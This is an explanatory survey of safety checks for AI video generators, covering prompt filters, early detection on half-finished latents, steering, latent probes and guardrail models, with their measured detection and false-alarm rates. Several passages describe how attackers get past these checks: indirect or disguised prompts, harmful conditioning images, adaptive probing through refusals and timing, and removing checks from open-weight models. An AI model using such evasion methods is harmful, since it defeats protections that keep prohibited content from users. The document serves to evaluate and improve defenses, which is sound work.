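# Defenses that act during and after video generation against jailbreak prompts

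## How video diffusion works and where a safety check can act

A video diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a video remains. Users direct the result with a written prompt, a picture or both. The companies that run these models prohibit some kinds of output. Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) drew up 12 categories of risk in *T2VSafetyBench*, ranging from pornography and gore to misinformation and trademark infringement, based on AI developers' usage policies and a survey of safety practitioners. A jailbreak prompt is designed to get prohibited content out of the model.

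The protection that takes the least compute is a prompt filter, which accepts or refuses the text before generation starts. Because it checks only the prompt and not the video, attackers can get harmful videos by phrasing their requests indirectly. Researchers have therefore built defenses that act later, on the unfinished or finished video. The value of such a defense depends on how well it holds against an attacker who adapts to it and how much legitimate video it blocks or spoils.

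### From prompt to frames

Suppose someone asks for a video of a man lying still on a kitchen floor in a pool of red syrup. The request contains no violent words, but the clip will probably look like the aftermath of a killing. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's video generator, describes the stages such a request goes through. Wan is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it.

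A language model first rewrites the prompt to add visual detail and plausible motion, because users tend to write only a few words and the training captions were much longer. A text encoder then converts the rewritten prompt into a text embedding, a sequence of 512 vectors that will condition the video.

The generator works on latents, which are compressed blocks of numbers, rather than on pixels. During training, an encoder compresses each real video into a latent, and a matching decoder turns latents back into pixels. Wan's encoder shrinks a video by a factor of four in time and eight in each spatial direction, and keeps 16 numbers at every remaining position. A clip of 81 frames at 832 by 480 pixels holds about 97 million color values. Its latent has a grid of 21 by 60 by 104 positions, which hold about 2.1 million numbers in total. To make a new video from text, the system fills a latent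 of this shape with random noise.

Then the denoising steps begin, typically around 50 of them in Wan. At each step a neural network takes the noisy latent, the step number and the text embedding, and estimates the noise. A fixed rule, the sampler, removes part of it. The network acquired this ability in training, where developers mixed known noise into the latents of real videos:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

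Here $x_0$ is the clean latent, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $x_t$ is the mixture at step $t$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the proportions: near 0 the latent is almost all noise, near 1 almost all video. During generation $t$ counts down toward 0. Since the network supplies an estimate of the noise, one can solve the equation for the clean latent, as Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, did for images. With a prompt added, the formula reads:

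$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The term $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise estimate from the network with parameters $\theta$, and $c$ is the condition, which can be the text embedding, an input picture or both. The result $\hat{x}_0$ is the predicted clean latent, the model's estimate at step $t$ of the finished latent. The sampler of Song and colleagues computes $\hat{x}_0$ at every step before adding back a smaller share of the estimated noise, so a defense can use it without extra computation. The prediction is much rougher early in the run than later, because an error in the noise estimate enters $\hat{x}_0$ multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$, which is about 10 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01 and 1 when it is 0.5.

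Wan's network predicts a velocity, which is the clean latent minus the noise. Its timestep $t$ runs in the opposite direction, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for clean video, so the predicted clean latent is $x_t+(1-t)\,u$, where $u$ is the estimated velocity. Developers can fit the same kind of check to either family.

Many generators also strengthen the pull of the prompt with classifier-free guidance, the method of Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. The network runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty condition, and the sampler amplifies the difference. Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, write it for video as

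$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty condition, $w$ is the guidance weight and $\tilde\epsilon$ is the estimate that the sampler uses in place of $\epsilon_\theta$. At $w=1$ the formula returns the ordinary prompted estimate, and larger values push beyond it. (The weight in Ho and Salimans is smaller by one.) Whoever controls the sampler can also replace the empty condition with a description of, say, bloodshed, so that the video moves away from it. That option disappears in a model that runs without guidance. *ViDecide* (2026), a project on step-by-step planning in video, samples in five steps with none.

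After the last step the decoder turns the latent into frames.

### Where a defense can act

The syrup request passes through seven points where a defense can intervene, and the first is the prompt. A filter can refuse the text, or a language model can rewrite it into something safer. If the system also rewrites prompts for quality, a filter applied only to the user's words does not check the text that conditions the video.

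A defense can edit the text embedding to change a prompt's meaning without changing its words. *SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier method, SAFREE, which keeps the embedding away from regions that correspond to harmful concepts. The embedding of a prompt about syrup on a floor may well lie outside those regions.

During sampling, a classifier can examine the predicted clean latent after a few steps, and the operator can stop the run if, for example, a body in a pool of blood is taking shape. This check doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, but noise makes the content harder to classify. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generators, found that classifiers built for finished pictures do little better than guessing on noisy intermediate ones. Repeated decoding is also slow, so *FlowGuard* instead uses a single linear map to produce a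 small, coarse picture. This cut decoding time from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 and peak GPU memory by over 97%.

A defense can also act at two points inside the network. Most current video models are transformers, which cut the latent into patches (32,760 of them for the 81-frame clip above) and process them through a stack of blocks. Each block outputs one vector per patch, and this set of vectors is called the hidden state. A defense can read the hidden state or add to it. Kundu and colleagues add a fixed direction during the first half of the denoising steps, because those steps determine the overall content and coarse motion, while later ones refine appearance. Under classifier-free guidance, the direction has to be added in both runs, since the formula would otherwise multiply its effect by $w$.

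Words influence regions of the video through cross-attention in each block. For every patch, cross-attention computes weights over the words, $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{D})$, and mixes in the words' content in those proportions. $Q$ holds one query vector per patch, $K$ holds one key vector per word, and $D$ is the length of these vectors. Lowering a word's contribution reduces its influence on the video. Liang and colleagues intervene in cross-attention because they hypothesize that jailbreak prompts cause abnormally strong responses to particular words.

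The sixth point where a check can act is the decoded frames. An image classifier can check them one at a time (a frame-sampled check), or a video guardrail model can judge the clip as a video against a safety policy. The last point is release to the viewer. The operator of an ordinary clip service can hold a video back until every check has finished, but a model that generates a live stream chunk by chunk is still producing later chunks while people watch the earlier ones.

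*Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (Pang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) sorts defenses by their level of access to the model. "Model-free" defenses, such as prompt filters and classifiers on finished output, don't use the model's internals. "Model-read" defenses inspect internal values, such as the predicted clean latent, and can stop the run but change nothing else. "Model-write" defenses change the parameters or the sampling. They include steering, which moves sampling away from unsafe content at run time without retraining.

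A company that buys video through another firm's interface can add only model-free checks. A filter or detector that errs refuses a legitimate request, while steering that errs produces a video that is not quite what the user asked for, which is harder to notice and count. Pang and colleagues prefer reading because it saves the computation needed to finish an unsafe video and avoids the loss of quality that changing the model can cause. Kundu and colleagues object that filters at either end leave the model as capable of producing unsafe video as before, and that an adversary can bypass them. That is true, but someone who can delete a filter from a downloaded model can also delete a steering routine.

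The first tools came from image generators. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model from 2022, shipped with an output checker that blocked any picture too close to one of 17 stored concepts. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) reported that simple changes to the prompt reliably got past it. In 2023 Schramowski and colleagues introduced safety guidance. According to Pang and colleagues, this method alters the guidance formula with a few predefined concepts to redirect harmful prompts.

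### What video adds

Generating a video takes "tens of times" longer than generating an image, according to Pang and colleagues. In their tests, a 50-step run took between 27 and 85 seconds depending on the model, while the first three steps took 2 to 5 seconds, so stopping a video early can save most of the generation time. Generation times now vary much more between models. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports times on a single Nvidia B200 GPU at roughly 480p. Models that produce a whole clip at once took between 11 seconds and 26 minutes, and the paper's own chunk-by-chunk model took 36 milliseconds per response. Stopping the slowest model a tenth of the way through would save about 23 minutes. The chunk-by-chunk model uses only two denoising steps per chunk, which leaves little opportunity for an early check.

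Harm in a video can also be brief. The automated judging in *T2VSafetyBench* sampled one frame per second. At 16 frames per second, that skips 15 of every 16 frames and can miss half a second of gore. A video can be harmful even if no single frame is, as in Miao and colleagues' example of a billboard that shows one half of an obscenity and then the other.

Harmful content can also come from an image, because many generators accept a conditioning image, which the video starts from or follows. *VPA-Guard* (2026) paired images that carried harmful visual instructions with vague text that would not trigger a text filter. On the two models with the tighter built-in protections, the attack succeeded 74.8% of the time for Google's Veo 3.1 and 81.2% for Hailuo, from the Chinese company MiniMax.

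### Three attackers

Whether a defense is good depends on who is attacking. An outside attacker can send prompts or pictures and see the outputs, but has no access to the model's parameters or internal values. Liang and colleagues and Pang and colleagues both assume this kind of attacker, and Pang and colleagues also allow for automated searches that optimize the prompt.

An informed attacker uses the same interface as other users but knows which classifier the operator runs, and perhaps at which step and with what threshold. This attacker can test attacks on a copy of the defense. Someone who has the model's weights can remove the check, swap the sampler or retrain the model.

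In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the particular defense or adjusts to its responses. Attackers without inside knowledge can still adapt, because each refusal reveals something about what the defense blocks. Timing can also reveal how the defense works, since a request that fails after three seconds instead of sixty was probably stopped by a check partway through generation. A fixed list of jailbreak prompts that predates the defense doesn't test adaptation, so a good score on it is weak evidence that the defense would stop an adaptive attacker, with or without inside knowledge.

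### Detection rates and attack success

A safety check's true positive rate is the share of unsafe videos it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless videos it flags. Pang and colleagues report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate. A stricter threshold usually raises both the true and false positive rates, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

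The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common unsafe requests are. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests lead to unsafe video, a check with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2% catches 950 of them and wrongly flags 1,980 of the other 99,000. About two thirds of the flagged videos are then harmless. On a test set that is half unsafe, like the one Pang and colleagues used, 98% of the same check's flags would be correct.

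Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that end in unsafe video. Liang and colleagues define the risk as the probability of an unsafe output over a given distribution of adversarial prompts, so it depends on both the system and the attack. For example, *TrajShield* (2026) measured a 44% success rate on Hailuo, with no added defense, for unsafe prompts from practical use, while *VPA-Guard* reported 81.2% for attacks that used pictures. A low rate can also reflect a weak generator. Miao and colleagues found that models with poor comprehension may look safer because they fail to render the more abstract kinds of harm, so the drop relative to the same model undefended is a more useful measure of a defense than the rate alone.

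Papers also differ in what they count as one attempt. *TrajShield* reports attack success rates below 6% for every model in that test when its defense is on. If an attacker succeeds on 6% of tries and the tries are independent, twenty tries give a 71% chance of at least one unsafe video. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer tries.

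## Detection tests on half-finished videos

A defense can stop a harmful video early only if it can recognize the harm after a few denoising steps. Pang and colleagues tested this with Latent Variable Defense, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025 as the first defense built for video generators. They used a deterministic sampler, so the latent at any step, together with the prompt, fixes the finished video. It is still an open question whether a classifier can tell from that latent if the video will be harmful.

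### A vote over the first steps

At each sampling step, the defense computes the predicted clean latent, decodes it into frames and passes them to a classifier, which outputs 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. Because early predictions are rougher, Pang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for every step. They also trained separate classifiers for each of five categories of unsafe video, so a generator that runs for 50 steps has 250 classifiers. Each is a copy of VideoMAE, a pretrained video-recognition model, with new output layers. Training took less than ten minutes per classifier, or at most about 42 hours for all 250.

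Two settings turn these outputs into a decision. The number of steps that count is $\eta$, and $\lambda$ is the share of them that must come out unsafe. If $s_j$ is the output at the $j$-th step of the run, the defense stops the video when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\eta}s_j\;\ge\;\lambda\,\eta$$

Suppose the video of the man in red syrup gets the votes 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 over its first five steps. The sum is 3. At $\lambda=0.6$ the threshold is $0.6\times5=3$, so the defense stops the video. At $\lambda=1$ the threshold is 5, so the defense allows the video.

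The operator doesn't always have to wait for the last vote. At $\lambda=0.6$, the third unsafe vote comes at step four, so step five can't change the result. Pang and colleagues also describe a running check, which compares the unsafe votes so far with $\lambda$ times the number of steps completed. If it started at the first step, it would stop the syrup video immediately at either setting, because one unsafe vote out of one meets any threshold. The check therefore needs a minimum number of steps before it can act.

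### What it caught and what it wrongly stopped

To collect unsafe videos, Pang and colleagues took prompts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and Lexica, a site for sharing prompts. They ran these through a generator called MagicTime and reduced the 5,607 resulting videos to 2,112 by removing duplicates and poor output. They recruited 600 people to rate the videos and kept the 403 who passed an attention check, each of whom judged 30 videos. The raters consistently found 937 videos unsafe. For two other generators, AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter, the researchers labeled the videos themselves, using the raters' judgments as a guide.

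The largest categories were distorted or weird videos (590) and terrifying ones (579), followed by pornographic (445), violent or bloody (204) and political (39). A video could belong to several categories. Operators' rules mostly target things like pornography and gore, so the test probably includes videos that many services would allow.

The test sets contained 203 unsafe videos for MagicTime, 297 for AnimateDiff and 307 for VideoCrafter, each with an equal number of harmless ones. Each cell in the table below gives the share of unsafe videos caught, then the share of harmless videos passed.

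| Generator | First step only | All of the first 3 steps ($\lambda=1$) | At least 12 of the first 20 ($\lambda=0.6$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTime | 0.95 / 0.68 | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| AnimateDiff | 0.98 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.88 |
| VideoCrafter | 0.89 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.94 / 0.87 |

A single vote at the first step raised far too many false alarms, flagging about a third of MagicTime's harmless videos and almost half of VideoCrafter's. Requiring three unsafe votes in a row prevented most of these but detected somewhat fewer unsafe videos. Pang and colleagues say VideoCrafter did worst because its early predictions don't yet show recognizable objects. How early a check can work therefore depends on the generator, and an operator would have to measure it again for each new one.

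The threshold matters as much as the number of steps. Over twenty steps on MagicTime, $\lambda=1$ passed every harmless video but caught only 81% of the unsafe ones, while $\lambda=0.3$ caught 99% but wrongly stopped 26% of the harmless ones. Pang and colleagues picked the best $\lambda$ for each number of steps from these same results, so the figures in the table somewhat overstate the defense's performance. Even by these figures, the three-step version stops a tenth of legitimate MagicTime videos. On a service where unsafe requests are rare, these wrongful stops would far outnumber the correct ones.

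Pang and colleagues report a tenfold time saving from stopping MagicTime after five of its 50 denoising steps, about 8.5 seconds into an 85-second run. This figure excludes the time needed to decode and classify the predictions. Those checks also add time to legitimate requests, with no saving to offset it.

Pang and colleagues also trained a VideoMAE classifier on finished MagicTime videos, following an earlier output check for images called Unsafe Diffusion. It caught 98% of the unsafe videos but passed only 56% of the harmless ones, much worse than the three-step vote. This is odd because the finished video shows everything the early predictions show and more. Voting may explain part of the gap, but even the single first-step classifier passed more harmless videos. The finished-video check was probably a weak baseline, so I wouldn't take the comparison as evidence that early detection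 is more accurate. The two methods did work well together. Adding the finished-video check to a ten-step vote raised detection from 84% to 93%, while the share of harmless videos passed fell from 99% to 96%.

The defense was also worse at detecting political videos than other categories when only a few steps counted, which Pang and colleagues attribute to the small number of training examples. With twenty steps, detection of political videos came close to 0.95. They also put the names of five famous people into pornographic prompts, using 50 prompts per person. The defense caught between 0.78 and 0.98 of the resulting videos, depending on the person and the generator. The test covered only pornography, not harmless-looking fakes of politicians.

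### Disguised prompts and input pictures

Pang and colleagues ran an adversarial test with SneakyPrompt, an automated attack on image generators. It searches for substitute wording that gets past a safety filter while the output still matches the original request. They applied it with four search methods to NSFW-200, a set of sexual prompts, and got 74 to 156 adversarial prompts per method. They removed every harmless video, so the accuracy they report for this test is the share of unsafe videos caught.

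With twenty steps, the defense caught 0.91 to 0.99 of the videos, depending on the generator and search method. With three steps, it caught 0.78 to 0.91. On MagicTime, it caught 0.87 of the videos from the original NSFW-200 prompts in three steps and 0.97 in twenty, compared with 0.78 to 0.86 and 0.91 to 0.99 for the disguised prompts. Disguising the words therefore lowered detection a little at three steps and almost not at all at twenty. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, Pang and colleagues put accuracy on this test at nearly 1.0. The NDSS version's figure of "above 0.90" is more defensible, but it still holds only for the longer votes.

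This is good evidence that the detector doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, but weak evidence about an adaptive attacker. SneakyPrompt changes the text and tries to keep the picture the same, so it should hardly affect a detector that looks at the emerging picture. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025), a study of image generators, likewise found that Stable Diffusion's noise estimates stayed similar whether an unsafe request was plain or disguised.

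An attacker who knew about the detector would instead try to find a prompt whose finished video is harmful but whose early predictions look safe. Pang and colleagues didn't feed their detector's decisions back into SneakyPrompt, so the prompts they tested weren't selected to evade it. The voting rule also affects how hard the attack is. With three steps and $\lambda=1$, one safe vote is enough to release the video, while with twenty steps and $\lambda=0.6$, the attacker needs nine. Harm that takes shape late in the run, perhaps a slogan on a sign, might get past an early check without any search.

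The defense failed more clearly when videos were generated from pictures. Replacing the prompt with a conditioning image leaves the rest of the sampling process unchanged, so Pang and colleagues reused their text-to-video classifiers without retraining. They fed 200 unsafe pictures to AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter and kept 180 unsafe videos from each. With twenty steps and $\lambda=1$, the defense caught only 21% of the AnimateDiff videos, compared with 74% of those made from text. Some of the classifiers had misclassified the picture-driven runs as harmless, and at this setting a single such mistake makes the defense miss the video.

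Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.6 brought detection back to 0.87 on AnimateDiff and 0.97 on VideoCrafter. At 0.3 it reached 0.98 on AnimateDiff, but that setting also flagged 41% of the generator's harmless text-to-video clips. Pang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms on harmless videos made from pictures, so an operator who wants to reuse the classifiers this way doesn't know how many of those videos a lower $\lambda$ would flag.

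### Cheaper checks on newer generators

The three generators in these tests grew out of Stable Diffusion, and larger transformer models have since overtaken them. In *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied two transformer generators, CogVideoX-5B and Wan2.1-1.3B. They tried to predict early which videos would fail to match their prompts, not which would be harmful. At each step they turned the predicted clean latent into a small preview and scored it with ViCLIP, a model that measures how well a video fits a text.

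On 1,800 prompts, the gap between the preview's score and the finished video's score fell sharply over roughly the first 10 of 50 steps, then leveled off. The detector decided at step 11 on average for CogVideoX and step 10 for Wan. This suggests that a video's general content can be read early in generation on transformers too. It is less certain that this extends to safety, since a mismatch with the prompt is often a coarse error. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their scorers miss subtle failures such as fine motion artifacts, and brief or small harmful content could be just as hard to catch.

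Their timings show that Latent Variable Defense would be slow on such a model. CogVideoX's decoder takes about 4 seconds per call on an Nvidia A100 GPU, roughly as long as a denoising step. Twenty checks would therefore add about 40% to the denoising time of every legitimate video and reduce the saving on a stopped video from 60% to about 20%. Kwon and colleagues replaced the decoder with a tiny network that produces a preview in 19.7 milliseconds, and the whole check takes 39.2 milliseconds. The preview has only about one frame for every four in the finished video, so it might miss gore that appears only briefly. But such a fast check makes early stopping very attractive for large models. Wan2.1-14B took 67 seconds per step for 81 frames at 720p, so stopping it at step 10 of 50 would save about 45 minutes.

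Latent probing also reduces computation by using a small classifier on the latent directly, without decoding it. Khatri and Prabhu (2026) built such a probe for CogVideoX-5B in *Latent Space Probing for Adult Content Detection in Video Generative Models*. They collected 11,039 ten-second clips, 5,086 from adult websites and 5,953 from YouTube, and converted them into the model's latents. Their best probe has about 11 million parameters and combines convolutions with a transformer that compares the latent's frames over time. It detected 96% of the adult clips in the test set, and 98.6% of its flags were correct. A simpler convolutional probe detected 87.5% of the adult clips, and 80.5% of its flags were correct.

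The better probe takes 5.4 milliseconds per clip, while SafeWatch, a video guardrail model with 8 billion parameters, takes 3 to 5 seconds. SafeWatch also covers more categories, so the times are not directly comparable. The probe runs after the last denoising step, so blocking a video at that point saves the decoding but none of the denoising. The test is also easier than the real task. Khatri and Prabhu used real clips, and they warn that latents from generated videos may differ. Pornography is easy to distinguish from cooking shows and vlogs, and a probe could partly learn to tell the websites apart. A test with generated medical scenes or beach videos would measure over-blocking better. Khatri and Prabhu did not test the probe against attacks.

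Work on images has gone further in combining the two ideas of reading latents without decoding them and checking before the run ends. *InGuard* (2026), a system from Alibaba, includes a detector that reads the predicted clean latent about halfway through the run. The detector is a standard image classifier with its first layer changed to accept latents. It was first trained to produce the same internal features from an image's latent as an unmodified copy produced from the image itself, and then trained on safety labels. *InGuard* reports accuracy close to that of a check on the finished picture. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a small probe on the predicted clean latent, trained to reproduce the scores that two ordinary image checks give the decoded picture.

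These probes still need labeled examples of what they are meant to catch. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) offers a more general tool. CLIP is a model that measures how well a picture matches a description, and Latent-CLIP does the same for a latent. In principle, an operator could add a new prohibited category by describing it. The paper's moderation experiment used Latent-CLIP's scores to adjust the starting noise of an image generator, SDXL-Turbo, to steer the result away from inappropriate content. This worked about as well as using ordinary CLIP on decoded pictures, and slightly better for violence and shocking images, with less computation. The experiment tested only steering, so it did not measure how often a yes-or-no filter built on these scores would err.

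Having to train new classifiers for every generator is still a practical obstacle. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this for images by using one shared detector. Only the linear map that makes the coarse pictures has to be fitted to each generator, which takes as few as 100 examples and no safety labels. At step 20 of 50, the detector was right 86% to 91% of the time on the five generators it had trained on, and 74% to 89% of the time on four others. Overall accuracy understates the safety problem on two of those four, where the detector missed about a third of the unsafe images.

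Other detectors read the network's internal activity. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) uses hidden states from the early steps of Stable Diffusion's network, because changing the prompt later has little effect on the image. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) found that simple linear classifiers could pick up strong safety signals in image generators' early responses to the prompt. Collecting such signals takes almost no extra computation, since the generator produces them anyway. Yang and colleagues object that these detectors tend to depend on one model's architecture, so a company that runs several generators would have to build and maintain several detectors.

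### What few-step generators leave to save

A check that stops a run after $\eta$ of $N$ steps saves $1-\eta/N$ of the denoising. With 50 steps, a check after three steps saves 94%, and one after twenty saves 60%. Some newer generators need far fewer steps, so a check after the same number of steps saves a smaller share. *InGuard* avoided half of the steps or slightly more on the requests it stopped midway. One of its five generators, Z-Image-Turbo, runs for only nine steps, so stopping after the fourth saves 55.6%.

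For a five-step video generator like the one in *ViDecide*, a three-step vote would save 40% of the steps, and a twenty-step vote would be impossible. The operator would probably also have to retrain the classifiers, because predictions after three steps of a five-step run look different from those after three steps of a fifty-step run. Even the fast preview check of Kwon and colleagues would take longer than generation with the chunk-by-chunk model of Chou and colleagues, which needs 36 milliseconds per response, although the two teams used different hardware.

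When a generator uses one step per image, as in the Latent-CLIP experiment, a test before decoding can save only the decoding. But decoding takes up a larger share of the total time when there are fewer steps. If it takes as long as one denoising step, it makes up about 2% of a 50-step run and 20% of a four-step run. A probe on the finished latent, like that of Khatri and Prabhu, may therefore be the more useful design for fast generators. In live streams, the main concern is what viewers see before the video is stopped. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) uses a lightweight guard on hidden states to decide when to run a more compute-intensive detector.

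## Detection tests on finished videos

After decoding, the frames are free of diffusion noise, and operators can check them with ordinary image and video models instead of classifiers trained on one generator's latents. However, the operator has already used the compute needed to generate the whole video. A check that scores sampled frames separately needs a rule for combining the scores, while a video guardrail model judges several frames together.

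### Combining scores from single frames

NVIDIA built a frame-sampled check for Cosmos, its family of video generators for developing robots and self-driving cars, and described it in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025). The SigLIP image encoder turns every frame into an embedding, a vector that summarizes the picture. A small neural network assigns each embedding to one of several safe or unsafe classes. If any frame falls in an unsafe class, the system blocks the whole video.

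A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) and human annotators labeled the training data. NVIDIA also generated synthetic videos to cover rare kinds of content. Its red team, the staff who try to break the system, annotated more than 10,000 prompt-video pairs and marked where the unsafe content started and ended. Those annotations would be well suited to measuring a frame-level filter, but NVIDIA's account of the filter gives no detection rate or false positive rate.

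A second output filter pixelates every face larger than 20 by 20 pixels. The pixelation hardly matters in a driving simulation, but it would spoil most videos of people on a consumer service.

*VBench++* (2024), a benchmark suite for comparing video generators, has a much more lenient rule. It runs three image classifiers on the frames: one for nudity, one for sexual and other unsuitable content, and one for things like violence and self-harm. A frame counts as unsafe if any of the three flags it, but the video counts as unsafe only if more than half its frames do. If $s_i$ is 1 for an unsafe frame and 0 for a safe one, the two rules for a video of $n$ frames are

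$$\text{Cosmos: }\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\ge 1\qquad\qquad \text{VBench++: }\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i>\frac{n}{2}$$

If an 81-frame clip, about five seconds long, shows a cook slicing into a hand, the wound might be visible for only 8 frames, or half a second. A classifier that gets every frame right would give a sum of 8, so the Cosmos rule would block the clip. The VBench++ rule would pass it because that rule needs 41 flagged frames to block a clip. If the cook were only slicing beets and the classifier mistook the juice for blood in a single frame, the Cosmos rule would block the harmless clip and the VBench++ rule would pass it.

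The Cosmos rule therefore needs an extremely accurate classifier. If the classifier wrongly flags a share $p$ of harmless frames and its errors are independent, the rule blocks a harmless video of $n$ frames with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For 81 frames, that is 8% when $p$ is 0.1% and 56% when $p$ is 1%. The true rates are probably lower, because neighboring frames look alike and errors tend to come in runs. But long runs of errors also cause the majority rule to block harmless videos. A classifier that mistakes red syrup for blood will probably do so in most frames that show it, and then both rules block the video of the man on the kitchen floor.

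A majority rule is reasonable for comparing generators, and *VBench++* set its thresholds through experiments with human judgments. But it would be a poor filter, since it lets through up to 40 frames of gore in an 81-frame clip. Changing the threshold can't help with harm that depends on the order of events, because pooled frame scores ignore order. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) proves this for pooling by the maximum score.

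### SafeWatch: a guardrail that takes a written policy

*SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, to judge videos against policies supplied as text. The default policies cover sexual content, abuse, violence, misinformation, illegal activities and extremism. Each policy lists what to block and may list exceptions. For example, the sexual content policy allows breastfeeding, art and dance. The model describes the video, decides whether it violates each policy and explains its answers. An operator can change the rules by editing the text, whereas adding a class to the Cosmos filter would require new training.

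Frames and policies together make a long input that is slow to process, so Chen and colleagues shorten the video first. A small network divides it into events, and the guardrail receives one frame from each. Their training videos average 57 seconds and 7.3 events, so the guardrail gets about one frame for every eight seconds. This saves a lot of computation, but the chosen frame can leave out something brief within an event.

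SafeWatch also encodes the policies in parallel and gives them all the same position in the input. In the original InternVL2-8B, the attention a policy received correlated strongly with its place in the list (−0.90). In SafeWatch the correlation is −0.09, so the order of the policies should hardly matter.

Finally, the model discards most of the picture. Each frame is a set of tokens, vectors that represent patches of the image. For policy $i$ and token $j$, the model computes a relevance score

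$$r_i^j=\frac{Q_{\pi_i}K_{v_j}}{\sum_k Q_{\pi_k}K_{v_j}}$$

where $Q_{\pi_i}$ is the query vector of the policy and $K_{v_j}$ the key vector of the token. The score measures how well the token matches this policy relative to all the others, and the model keeps only the highest-scoring tokens for each policy. Chen and colleagues could drop up to 90% of the tokens and lose less than 1% in accuracy. At 95%, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 65.3%.

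All this only cut the time per video from 4.3 seconds to 3.9, probably because the model still has to write its explanation word by word. Human raters gave those explanations 8.2 out of 10 on real videos, compared with 7.6 for GPT-4o's. A clear explanation helps a moderator handle an appeal, but the raters compared each one with a reference answer, so a high score doesn't show that the stated reason produced the verdict.

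### Training data and results

Chen and colleagues also built the dataset, SafeWatch-Bench, from online videos and generated ones. Six AI models annotated the videos. For each event, one model proposed a label and an explanation, the others supported or opposed them, and a stronger model such as GPT-4o decided whether the six agreed. People then checked a sample from each batch of 64 videos. They rejected 448 of 3,247 batches on first review and discarded 106 after a second attempt.

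The paper reports a dataset of 2 million videos, but the surviving batches hold only about 201,000. That matches the 199,604 training and 1,420 test videos counted by Yang, Mei and colleagues (2026) in *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization*. The 2 million figure may refer to shorter clips cut from the videos.

On real videos, SafeWatch reached an average accuracy of 72.6% across the six categories, compared with 43.4% for GPT-4o and 29.1% for the InternVL2-8B model it started from. On generated videos it reached 72.0%, compared with 44.8% for GPT-4o. Its accuracy on abuse fell from 71.3% on real videos to 53.3% on generated ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the generators, which had trouble depicting complex behavior such as abuse.

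SafeWatch's lead over GPT-4o depends heavily on the answer format. When Chen and colleagues asked only for labels, with no description or explanation, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 82.2% and SafeWatch's to 91.4%, shrinking the gap from 29 points to 9. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from requiring a long structured answer, which SafeWatch was trained to give and GPT-4o was not.

Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OmniGuard*, extended the same approach from video to text, images and audio, whereas SafeWatch looks only at frames. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 210,000 examples with explanations written by larger models. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) is a similar reasoning guardrail for the same four media. Sound matters more now that generators produce it along with the video. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for such generators, tests SafeWatch-8B and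 GuardReasoner-Omni-3B among other guardrails.

### SafeLens: a quick check first

All of these guardrails use about as much computation on a birthday party as on an ambiguous fight scene. *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) instead settles easy clips with a fast check. It gives between 2 and 20 frames, at most one per second, to Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. The model processes the frames and the policy once, without generating text. A small probe then converts the model's hidden states into probabilities for the six harmful categories and "safe." If the highest probability is at least 0.9, that class is the verdict.

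Otherwise, a second model writes a caption for each frame. The system adds the captions and the probe's probabilities to the prompt, and the vision-language model reasons in writing before it decides. The fast stage takes 0.04 seconds on an Nvidia B200 GPU and the slow stage about 5. On the validation videos the fast stage settled 67.4% of clips, so the expected time is

$$0.04+(1-0.674)\times 5.0\approx 1.7\text{ seconds}$$

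The measured average on the test set was 1.76 seconds, compared with 9.52 seconds for Gemma4-31B, the slowest model in the comparison. The fast stage was right on 94.9% of the validation clips it settled, and the 5.1% it got wrong are not checked again.

Nahin and colleagues found wrong labels in SafeWatch's training data, such as a video with unverified medical claims marked as safe. To remove bad examples, they estimated how much each training video $i$ helps the model on a validation video $j$, using the product of two gradients:

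$$\mathcal I(i,j)=\nabla_\theta \ell_i\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell_j$$

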